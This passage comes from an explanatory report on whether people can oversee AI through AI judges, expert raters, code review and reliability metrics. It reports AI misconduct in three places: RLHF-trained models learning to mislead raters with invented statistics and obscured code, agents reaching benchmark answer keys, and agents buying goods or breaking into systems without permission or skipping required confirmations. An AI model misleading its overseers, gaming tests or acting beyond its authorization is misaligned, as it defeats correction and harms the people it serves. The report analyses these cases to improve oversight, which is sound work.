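The correction works when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers, five of them entirely correct, and gave some of the answers longer wording that added no content. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the top five answers included on average half of the correct ones before the correction and 82% after it. Four other cheap judges improved by 20 to 27 percentage points. Most of the strongest judges found all five correct answers without correction, though Xu and colleagues tested each on only one to three sets. On real summaries where people did prefer longer ones, the correction lowered the result from 52% to 43%.

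They propose two ways to find out what the judge is rewarding. One is to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Any preference between the two must be bias, so the tester can measure it without human verdicts. The other is to collect a few trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger AI judge, and apply the correction only if it does not reduce agreement with them. With ten or more comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials at each sample size, although the data cannot rule out failure on up to 6% of answer sets.

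Removing a bias can also make a judge less useful. Zhao, Wang and Chen gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore sources. Under the strictest, worse answers with sources no longer won, but the judges called many pairs a tie when both gave the same correct answer and one left out a step in the reasoning. Two human annotators had independently preferred the complete version in 91 of 100 such pairs. The judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong, so a test on clear errors would have missed the problem.

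Splitting the judging into two steps mostly corrected the bias. The first step removes source labels but keeps the reasoning, and the second compares what remains. The judges then recovered 96.5% to 100% of the better answers. But someone had to know about the bias to design these steps, and human verdicts showed that the strict instructions had gone too far.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

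Many developers use a judge from a different company to avoid favouritism, or combine several judges, assuming that the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

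| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or shared the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across different companies and designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

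Comparing models with random choice makes their agreement on wrong answers look high, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would fall for them too. Two models that answer correctly will also appear to share an error if the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so their figures do not show that models agree on wrong answers more than people do.

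They also studied 1,800 pairs of job adverts and CVs with 20 models. In a simulation of 20 firms, each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference is not all due to shared mistakes, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent.

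Kim and colleagues tested how shared mistakes affect grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model that served as judge overrated weaker models, often those from its own company most of all, and underrated stronger ones.

Dorner and colleagues show that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers the same 80 correctly, plus 5 others, and model B answers the same 80 correctly, plus 10 others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it approves every wrong answer and rejects every right one. It therefore gives A 95% and B 90%, although B is better. A judge's average agreement with people does little to rule out such errors. At 85% agreement, two models' true scores may have to differ by more than 30 percentage points before a tester can be sure which is better.

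Agreement between accurate models is hard to interpret, because they agree on most questions simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure that removes this effect. Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, the extra 9 percentage points are a little under half of the 19 possible. Kim and colleagues report that Goel's group also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favoured models like themselves.

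Krumdick and colleagues examined the cause more directly in *No Free Labels* (2025). They compared AI judges' verdicts with those of people who had marked 1,200 AI answers as correct or incorrect. The judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high. Giving them a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when given good human answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given AI-written ones. A person has to write the answer to each question only once, so this work can improve a judge's verdicts on many models.

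In the Google DeepMind experiments, people's mistakes overlapped only partly with the AI judge's. Among the 280 sentences where the AI judge was least confident, individual raters working alone correctly judged 61.5% of those it got wrong and 71.3% of those it got right. The sentences it got wrong were also harder for people, but raters still caught most of its errors. Jain and colleagues did not measure how many of those errors another company's AI judge would have caught.

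### What would settle the question

To compare people with AI judges as checkers, researchers could collect one AI judge's errors, mix them with cases it had judged correctly, and give the same set to a second AI judge and to human experts. If the second AI judge caught as many errors as the experts without raising more false alarms, people would have no advantage as checkers on that task. The experts would have to be as skilled as those an organisation would employ, and the AI judges would have to be current.

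The reference labels should come from a source other than the experts or the AI judges. Researchers could use planted errors or later events, much as the MASAI trial used cancers that appeared after a clear screening. They should also include cases where the first judge was confident and wrong, because dividing work by confidence never sends those cases to a person. They should use a separate set of cases to choose any confidence threshold.

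Researchers would need roughly 350 errors per checker to distinguish one that catches 70% of the first judge's errors from one that catches 60%, or somewhat fewer if both check the same errors. A judge that errs on 12.3% of cases makes that many errors in about 2,850 cases, while one that errs on 1% takes 35,000. Every case needs a reliable reference label, so the experiment becomes more expensive as the judges improve.

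## Whether people can still judge the work of stronger systems

A human expert can check an AI judge only if she can tell good work from bad. She may fail because experts hold different standards, because a convincing answer misleads her, or because she has too little time. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, an insurer can give its examiners more time per claim by hiring more of them, but hiring more examiners does not settle what counts as a fair decision.

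### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses for Jafari and colleagues, all using the same instructions. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. Each scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which of four models had written it.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. Over all eight factors it was 0.27, so the other 73% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings came from differences between raters or from chance.

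The coefficient also falls when the responses are similar, so a low value doesn't always mean that raters disagree widely. On average, the psychiatrists' ratings deviated by about half a point. The deviation was largest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60 points each) and smallest for those about attention-deficit disorder (0.46).

Much of the disagreement was systematic rather than random. One factor the psychiatrists rated was how clearly each response stated the AI's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient one gave a 4.

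In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they gave a response a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more practice would not have resolved the disagreement.

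The evidence for this is strongest for ratings of the AI's limits. On other factors, some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently, because each rated each response only once. The sample of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, is too small and narrow to show how common such differences are.

People can fail in this way even when the AI is no stronger than they are. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians, who were not rating AI, predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

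### What averaging does to the training signal

Developers usually average such ratings and train on the result. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the psychiatrists, *r* is 0.27, and averaging three of their ratings gives a reliability of about 0.52. Averaging nine would give 0.77, which counts as excellent. On the AI's limits, where *r* is only 0.09, reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists.

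A larger panel therefore makes the average more repeatable, but the average may still reflect a standard that nobody holds. Suppose a response suggests seeing a therapist but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. The lenient psychiatrist gives it a 4 and the strict one gives it a 2, so it averages 3. Both give another response a 3. A reward model trained on the averages learns to score the two responses equally, although neither psychiatrist did.

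Averaging can also leave a rater with almost no influence. The strict psychiatrist gave nearly every response a 2, so those ratings lower almost all the averages by a similar amount and seldom change which of two responses scores higher. A model learns from the differences between scores, so the other two psychiatrists would decide almost every comparison. The developer might still believe the training reflected all three views.

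Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts should state their approach before they rate, and that developers should keep ratings from each approach separate in the data. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review. The developer of a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in crisis, but a general chatbot has no such known group of users.

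### Answers trained to win approval

People can also agree on a standard and still approve work that fails it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this more likely. The study used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs.

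For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs, so they imitated how people check code. People in a pilot study typically tried two or three simple test cases, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

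Then 45 people with relevant experience judged whether outputs from before and after the training were correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
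| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. When the reward came from similar verdicts, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing statistics and argued for wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

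When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports using verifiable rewards where a program can check the answer fully. The reward in the programming experiment was also automatic, so that result is a warning about partial checks.

The judges had only three minutes for each reading question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need roughly 15 minutes to read. Groups of people without a time limit had established the correct answers. The experiment shows that training can produce models that mislead people in a hurry, but it doesn't show that careful readers could no longer find the mistakes. The models tested were also far weaker than today's.

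### From persuading people to misleading raters

Current models can argue better than nearly anyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance.

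| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a children's charity.

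These figures do not measure how often an AI could persuade a rater to approve a wrong answer. The participants gave opinions on policy, which have no reference label, and they had no particular reason to resist persuasion. A rater, by contrast, can check an answer against the evidence, and her employer can pay her for being right. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influence on human auditors as a danger but did not test it.

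The AI's lead probably came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When its speed and length were limited, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Length matters for rating too, because a rater who receives twenty factual claims at once can't check them all in three minutes. Developers could therefore limit the length of the arguments that raters see, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters.

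Models can also win approval through flattery. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5 and found almost the same level in Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.43) as in the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (1.42). Telling the models to challenge false premises reduced the average across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. This evidence is weak because a Gemini model assigned the scores, and Keough and people he knew checked a sample of them. He also did not test whether the flattery misled anyone.

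### More code than people can review

Even a reviewer who knows the right standard and is hard to fool needs time. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. It measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026.

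Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
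| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. By these percentages, the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, so people did detailed reviews more often than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the company's human reviews may have been unnecessary. The harm may also not have appeared yet, since these measures don't cover security incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

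AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no such increase in rounds, so the extra work may depend on the company or the type of project.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a survey of developers with interviews, suggests that teams turn to AI review because they have too much to review. Its results don't show that AI review solves this problem. In the survey, 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid, which also takes time.

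### When a person and an AI do better together

Even a reviewer with enough time may not improve an AI's decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many experiments with human-AI teams. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, teams often did worse than one of their members would have done alone. They were more likely to do better when the person was already more accurate than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task.

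The arithmetic of overruling helps to explain this. Suppose an AI makes a wrong decision with probability *e*. A person corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions, but also overrules a share *w* of its correct ones. The team makes fewer errors than the AI only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose an examiner corrects 40% of the claims assistant's errors.

| Assistant's error rate | Errors corrected in 100,000 decisions | Share of correct decisions she can overrule before she does net harm |
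|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 400 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 0.004% |

The more reliable an insurer's AI assistant becomes, the more careful a claims reviewer has to be about overruling it. She can overrule it more freely when a missed error does more harm than a mistaken correction. If a wrongful denial does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, and she only overrules denials, she can wrongly reverse up to 100 denials for each one she rightly reverses before the harm outweighs the benefit. The insurer can also have her send doubtful cases for a second review instead of changing the decision herself.

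How well people and AI work as a team depends on how they divide the work. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people improved the results because they handled the cases where the AI judge was unsure. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people and AI together appraised medical and scientific evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. It also cites research in which a more accurate AI made the team less useful, because people found its mistakes harder to predict.

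### When checking is easier than producing

One reason for optimism is that people can often check work they could not have done themselves, or not as quickly. A claims examiner might need an hour to find a clause in an 80-page policy, but she can confirm in a minute that the clause an assistant quotes is there.

Research is a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computers for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' write-ups as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

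The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments. One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. He could recognise this mistake without repeating the experiments.

The study is weaker evidence that experts catch faults that automatic checks miss. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and its final reports included many of the faults the authors later found. Only one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. The authors were better at recognising which faults were fatal, while the AI reviews listed these among many minor ones. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

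The authors had also worked on these questions for months and knew that an AI had written the papers. Most reviewers know less about the subject. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The authors were also better at this research than the agents, so the study does not show whether they could judge work beyond their own ability.

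Checking is no longer easier than doing the work when the mistake is an omission. The examiner has to read all 80 pages to make sure that no other clause overrides the one the assistant quoted. Checking is also hard when the result appears only later. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that reassuring a patient might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A system trained to win approval can also make its errors harder to find, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did by writing less readable code.

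### AI critics and debate

Amplified oversight means using AI to try to help people judge outputs that they could not judge well alone. An AI critic looks for faults in an output and explains them to the person checking it. For example, if an AI assistant denies an insurance claim, the critic might point to an exception on page 63 of the policy, and the examiner then has to read only that page.

In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT reviewed code better than individual people did. But Jain and colleagues report that people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone, so the experiment showed no benefit from keeping the person. A critic also helps only if most of its objections are right. Otherwise, the person using it spends time on false alarms or starts to ignore it.

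In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each will expose the other's false claims and a lie will be harder to defend than the truth. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as the contents of a passage the judge has not read. Khan and colleagues (2024), whom Wen and colleagues cite, reported that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Persuasive skill may therefore be less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent can reply.

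Debate has helped when the debaters know more than the judge, as a stronger system usually does. But a judge who can understand quotations from a passage she hasn't read may still be unable to follow a difficult step in an argument, even after both sides have explained it.

Two results from 2026 suggest that AI critics are more useful for finding possible faults than for deciding how much they matter. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviews identified many of the right problems but did not rank them well. In the *Level Up!* survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, while only 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have tested few of these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people, the errors that matter most here.

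### What would settle the question

Researchers could extend the experiment by Wen and colleagues to a series of increasingly capable models. The same experts would judge each model's outputs on problems whose answers the researchers had established independently. Some experts would work alone, and others would work with a critic or a debate. Some would have minutes, and others would have a day. An AI judge would mark the same outputs by itself.

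The most informative figures would be the share of wrong outputs the experts approved and the share of correct outputs they rejected. If neither rose as the models improved, people could still judge stronger systems on those tasks. If false approvals rose only among experts without aids, developers would have a reason to keep the experts and pay for the aids. If the AI judge did better than every human group on both measures, people would add little by checking outputs on those tasks.

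Kulveit and colleagues would use AI stand-ins for people in early tests and keep real participants for systems close to deployment. They acknowledge that the stand-ins probably show less fatigue and bias than real people. Fatigue and bias are central to whether people can still judge the work of stronger systems, so the experiment needs real participants.

A software company could find out what is lost without human review by randomly assigning code changes to human review, AI review or both, then counting failures and security problems in each group over the next year. It would have to exclude changes that could do serious harm.

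Psychiatrists could rate some responses again several weeks later to test whether they disagree with one another or are inconsistent in their own ratings. If each gave the same ratings as before but they still differed from one another, they would be applying different standards. Tracking patients could then show how they fare under each standard, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for more help.

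## Whether more capable systems need less steering in use

When an insurer gives its claims assistant a better model, the assistant gets more claims right, and the insurer may want fewer examiners to approve or correct the assistant's decisions. The success rate measures how often the assistant still fails, but whether the insurer can safely use fewer examiners also depends on how much harm those failures do and whether anyone can predict them.

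### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control to divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, which they measure in twelve ways.

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. An assistant that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next is inconsistent.
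- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a database changes its date format or a customer words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), and whether its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong (discrimination).
- Safety is how rarely it breaks a rule, and how little harm it does when it breaks one.

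Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare but severe failure.

To measure outcome consistency, they run a task several times and find the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The task then scores

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed it, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, explains the correction.

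| Successes in five runs | Earlier score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails a task every time gets the highest score for consistency. This is deliberate, because an insurer can plan around a kind of claim that its assistant always gets wrong.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered the 165 questions of GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. They also did the 26 airline tasks in tau-bench that remained after Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the other 24.

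The researchers ran each task five times. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that failed 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the airline tasks for broken rules.

The researchers also had to stop agents from looking up the answers. In the earlier GAIA runs, an agent could open a folder that contained the answer key or find the key on public websites. Some folder names also revealed which benchmark it was taking. They fixed all three problems before producing the final results.

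### What two years of better models changed

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the trend doesn't include the newest models.

Three of the tracker's pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show that the dimensions improved unevenly. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

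| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Share of runs without a broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but only slightly more consistent. The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, but the scores fit three runs, since each accuracy figure is a whole number of successes out of 78 but not out of 130. If there were three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

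The lack of a link between accuracy and consistency is clearer on GAIA, which has many more tasks. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent answered 79.2% of the questions correctly and the least accurate 12.9%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent was consistent mainly because it kept failing. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.60, which means its results varied on at least 40% of the questions.

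Agents also tended to take the same kinds of steps on each run but in a different order. An assistant that fills orders might check the stock before charging the customer's card on one run and afterwards on the next. Both runs can succeed, but if someone interrupts them halfway, only one has charged the customer for goods that may be out of stock. A person who steers such an agent step by step therefore can't rely on it to follow the order they saw before.

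Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes they were less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

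### How far to trust the comparison

Reliability improved less than accuracy, but the difference was smaller than the raw scores suggest. Across both benchmarks, the lowest-ranked agent scored 0.69 for reliability and the highest-ranked 0.87. Their accuracy was 16.7% and 74.6%. Between the two agents, the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the share of failed tasks fell by 70%.

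In another respect, the scores make progress look faster. The tracker calculates predictability as one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always claims to be 100% certain, the gap is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Its overall reliability score therefore rises when it solves more tasks, even if it is no better at recognising its failures.

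Differences in temperature may also have made some newer models look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't allow this setting, so they kept their usual randomness.

The software around the model also affects performance. On CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the software the Princeton team had first used. After correcting some of the grading by hand, the team put its score at 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved, according to Princeton University's *HAL* page. A better setup might raise reliability too, but the study cannot show by how much because it used only one setup per benchmark.

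### Whether enough capability brings reliability by itself

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, as many people expect of any good enough model. An agent that never fails is consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. They consider this irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect and researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

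If an agent's accuracy over a set of tasks is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², so even an accurate agent must be close to perfect before its accuracy guarantees high consistency.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

An agent with 80% accuracy can be anything from very erratic to perfectly consistent, but one with 99% accuracy has little room to be erratic. Greater capability therefore brings consistency, though mostly once accuracy reaches 99%, and only on tasks like those in the test.

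The same reasoning does not extend to harm. An assistant that errs once in 10,000 claims must be consistent, but its one error could be a missing date or a deleted database. High accuracy on a benchmark also does not guarantee robustness, because customers may word their requests in ways the benchmark does not cover.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that more reliability is not always better. An agent that produces the same ideas every time would be of little use to someone who wants ideas for an advertisement. They suggest that each organisation decide which dimensions of reliability matter for its purpose. An insurer would care a great deal about consistent decisions, but perhaps not at all about whether the assistant always opens the policy before the hospital bill.

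### Longer tasks and the constant-hazard model

Another measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person would need to do the task. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success. An insurer that can't accept failure on a fifth of its claims needs to know the horizon at 99% or higher.

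The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate it. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. In engineering, this chance is the hazard rate. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length *T*, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

success = (1/2)^(t / T)

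and its horizon at any success rate *p* is

horizon at p = T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks, the model predicts:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |
| 99.99% | 5 seconds |

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Even after a steep rise in the 50% horizon, an agent may therefore be able to do only a few minutes' work at the reliability an insurer needs.

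Under this model, the 50% horizon must double about six times before the agent can do ten-hour tasks with 99% reliability. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 3.3 doublings. If every doubling took equal work, every nine would too, as Karpathy said it does for self-driving cars.

The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much steering an agent needs. Suppose an examiner checks the agent's work at regular intervals and corrects any errors. If the agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, she must check every 8.7 minutes to keep the chance of an error between checks to 1%. If the horizon doubles to 20 hours, she can wait twice as long. But if the insurer responds by giving the agent tasks that are twice as long, and nobody checks its work, the agent fails just as often as before. Better agents need less steering for the same work, but people may offset this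 improvement by giving them harder work.

A constant hazard is a strong assumption. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes may complete longer tasks than the model predicts. The prediction can also be too optimistic, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If 2% of claim files are illegible and the assistant fails on all of them, its success rate cannot exceed 98% even on the shortest tasks, so it has no 99% horizon.

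### Agents that recognise their own likely failures

Examiners could do much less if the assistant handed over exactly the claims it was about to get wrong. Calibration alone is not enough to identify those claims. An assistant that is right on 80% of claims and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer cannot use its reports to choose which claims to send to an examiner.

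The insurer needs discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Newer models discriminate better on tau-bench, but they show no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the most recent models have become worse. When the researchers discarded the tau-bench tasks on which a model was least confident, most models' accuracy on the rest rose no more than if tasks had been discarded at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

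The effect on staffing is large. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of claims wrong and the insurer sends the claims with the lowest confidence scores to examiners. For the table, suppose also that the scores for the claims it gets right and the scores for the claims it gets wrong each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Discrimination | Error rate on the rest after handing over 20% of claims | Share to hand over to get 1% errors on the rest |
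|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | Impossible |
| 0.76 | 13.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 for discrimination on GAIA. At that level, a fifth of the claims would go to examiners, and the error rate on the rest would still be 13.5%. The exact shares depend on the bell curves, but moderate discrimination isn't enough to reach even 99% reliability this way.

The study may underestimate how well an agent's failures can be predicted. It used agents' ratings of their own confidence because ordinary customers can ask for these too. Developers have other methods, such as training a separate model to predict failures from the agent's actions. The study also collected the ratings only after the task was over, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

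### What approvals and interruptions can show

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. When a programmer reads an assistant's code before using it, an inconsistent suggestion is only an annoyance. Rabanser and colleagues think this explains why coding assistants became popular even though they aren't perfectly reliable. When a customer-service agent issues refunds by itself, no one checks its decisions first. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

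Between these extremes, a person may approve some actions, let others through and interrupt when something looks wrong. Companies can easily count approvals and interruptions, but the counts are hard to interpret, for example when an examiner who used to interrupt the assistant on eight of every 100 claims, each time rightly, now does so on four.

| Per 100 claims | At first | Now, if the assistant improved | Now, if she reads less carefully |
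|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's errors | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors she stops | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The insurer would record the same fall in interruptions whether the errors that get through had halved or tripled. To find out which had happened, it must have someone recheck a sample of the claims processed without interruption.

An increase in interruptions can be just as ambiguous. An experienced examiner may stop approving each step and instead watch the whole task, interrupting only when necessary. She would then interrupt more often than when she approved each step, but she might be supervising the assistant better.

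### Acting without permission

Some failures have little to do with ability. OpenAI's Operator was competent enough to buy a journalist's groceries, but it had no permission to do so. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also competent.

As models improve, developers can expect them to make fewer mistakes from lack of ability. But unauthorized actions might not become rarer, because a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle. Measuring only the success rate can even reward such actions. For example, if a test checks only whether an agent ordered eggs, an agent that skips the required user confirmation still passes.

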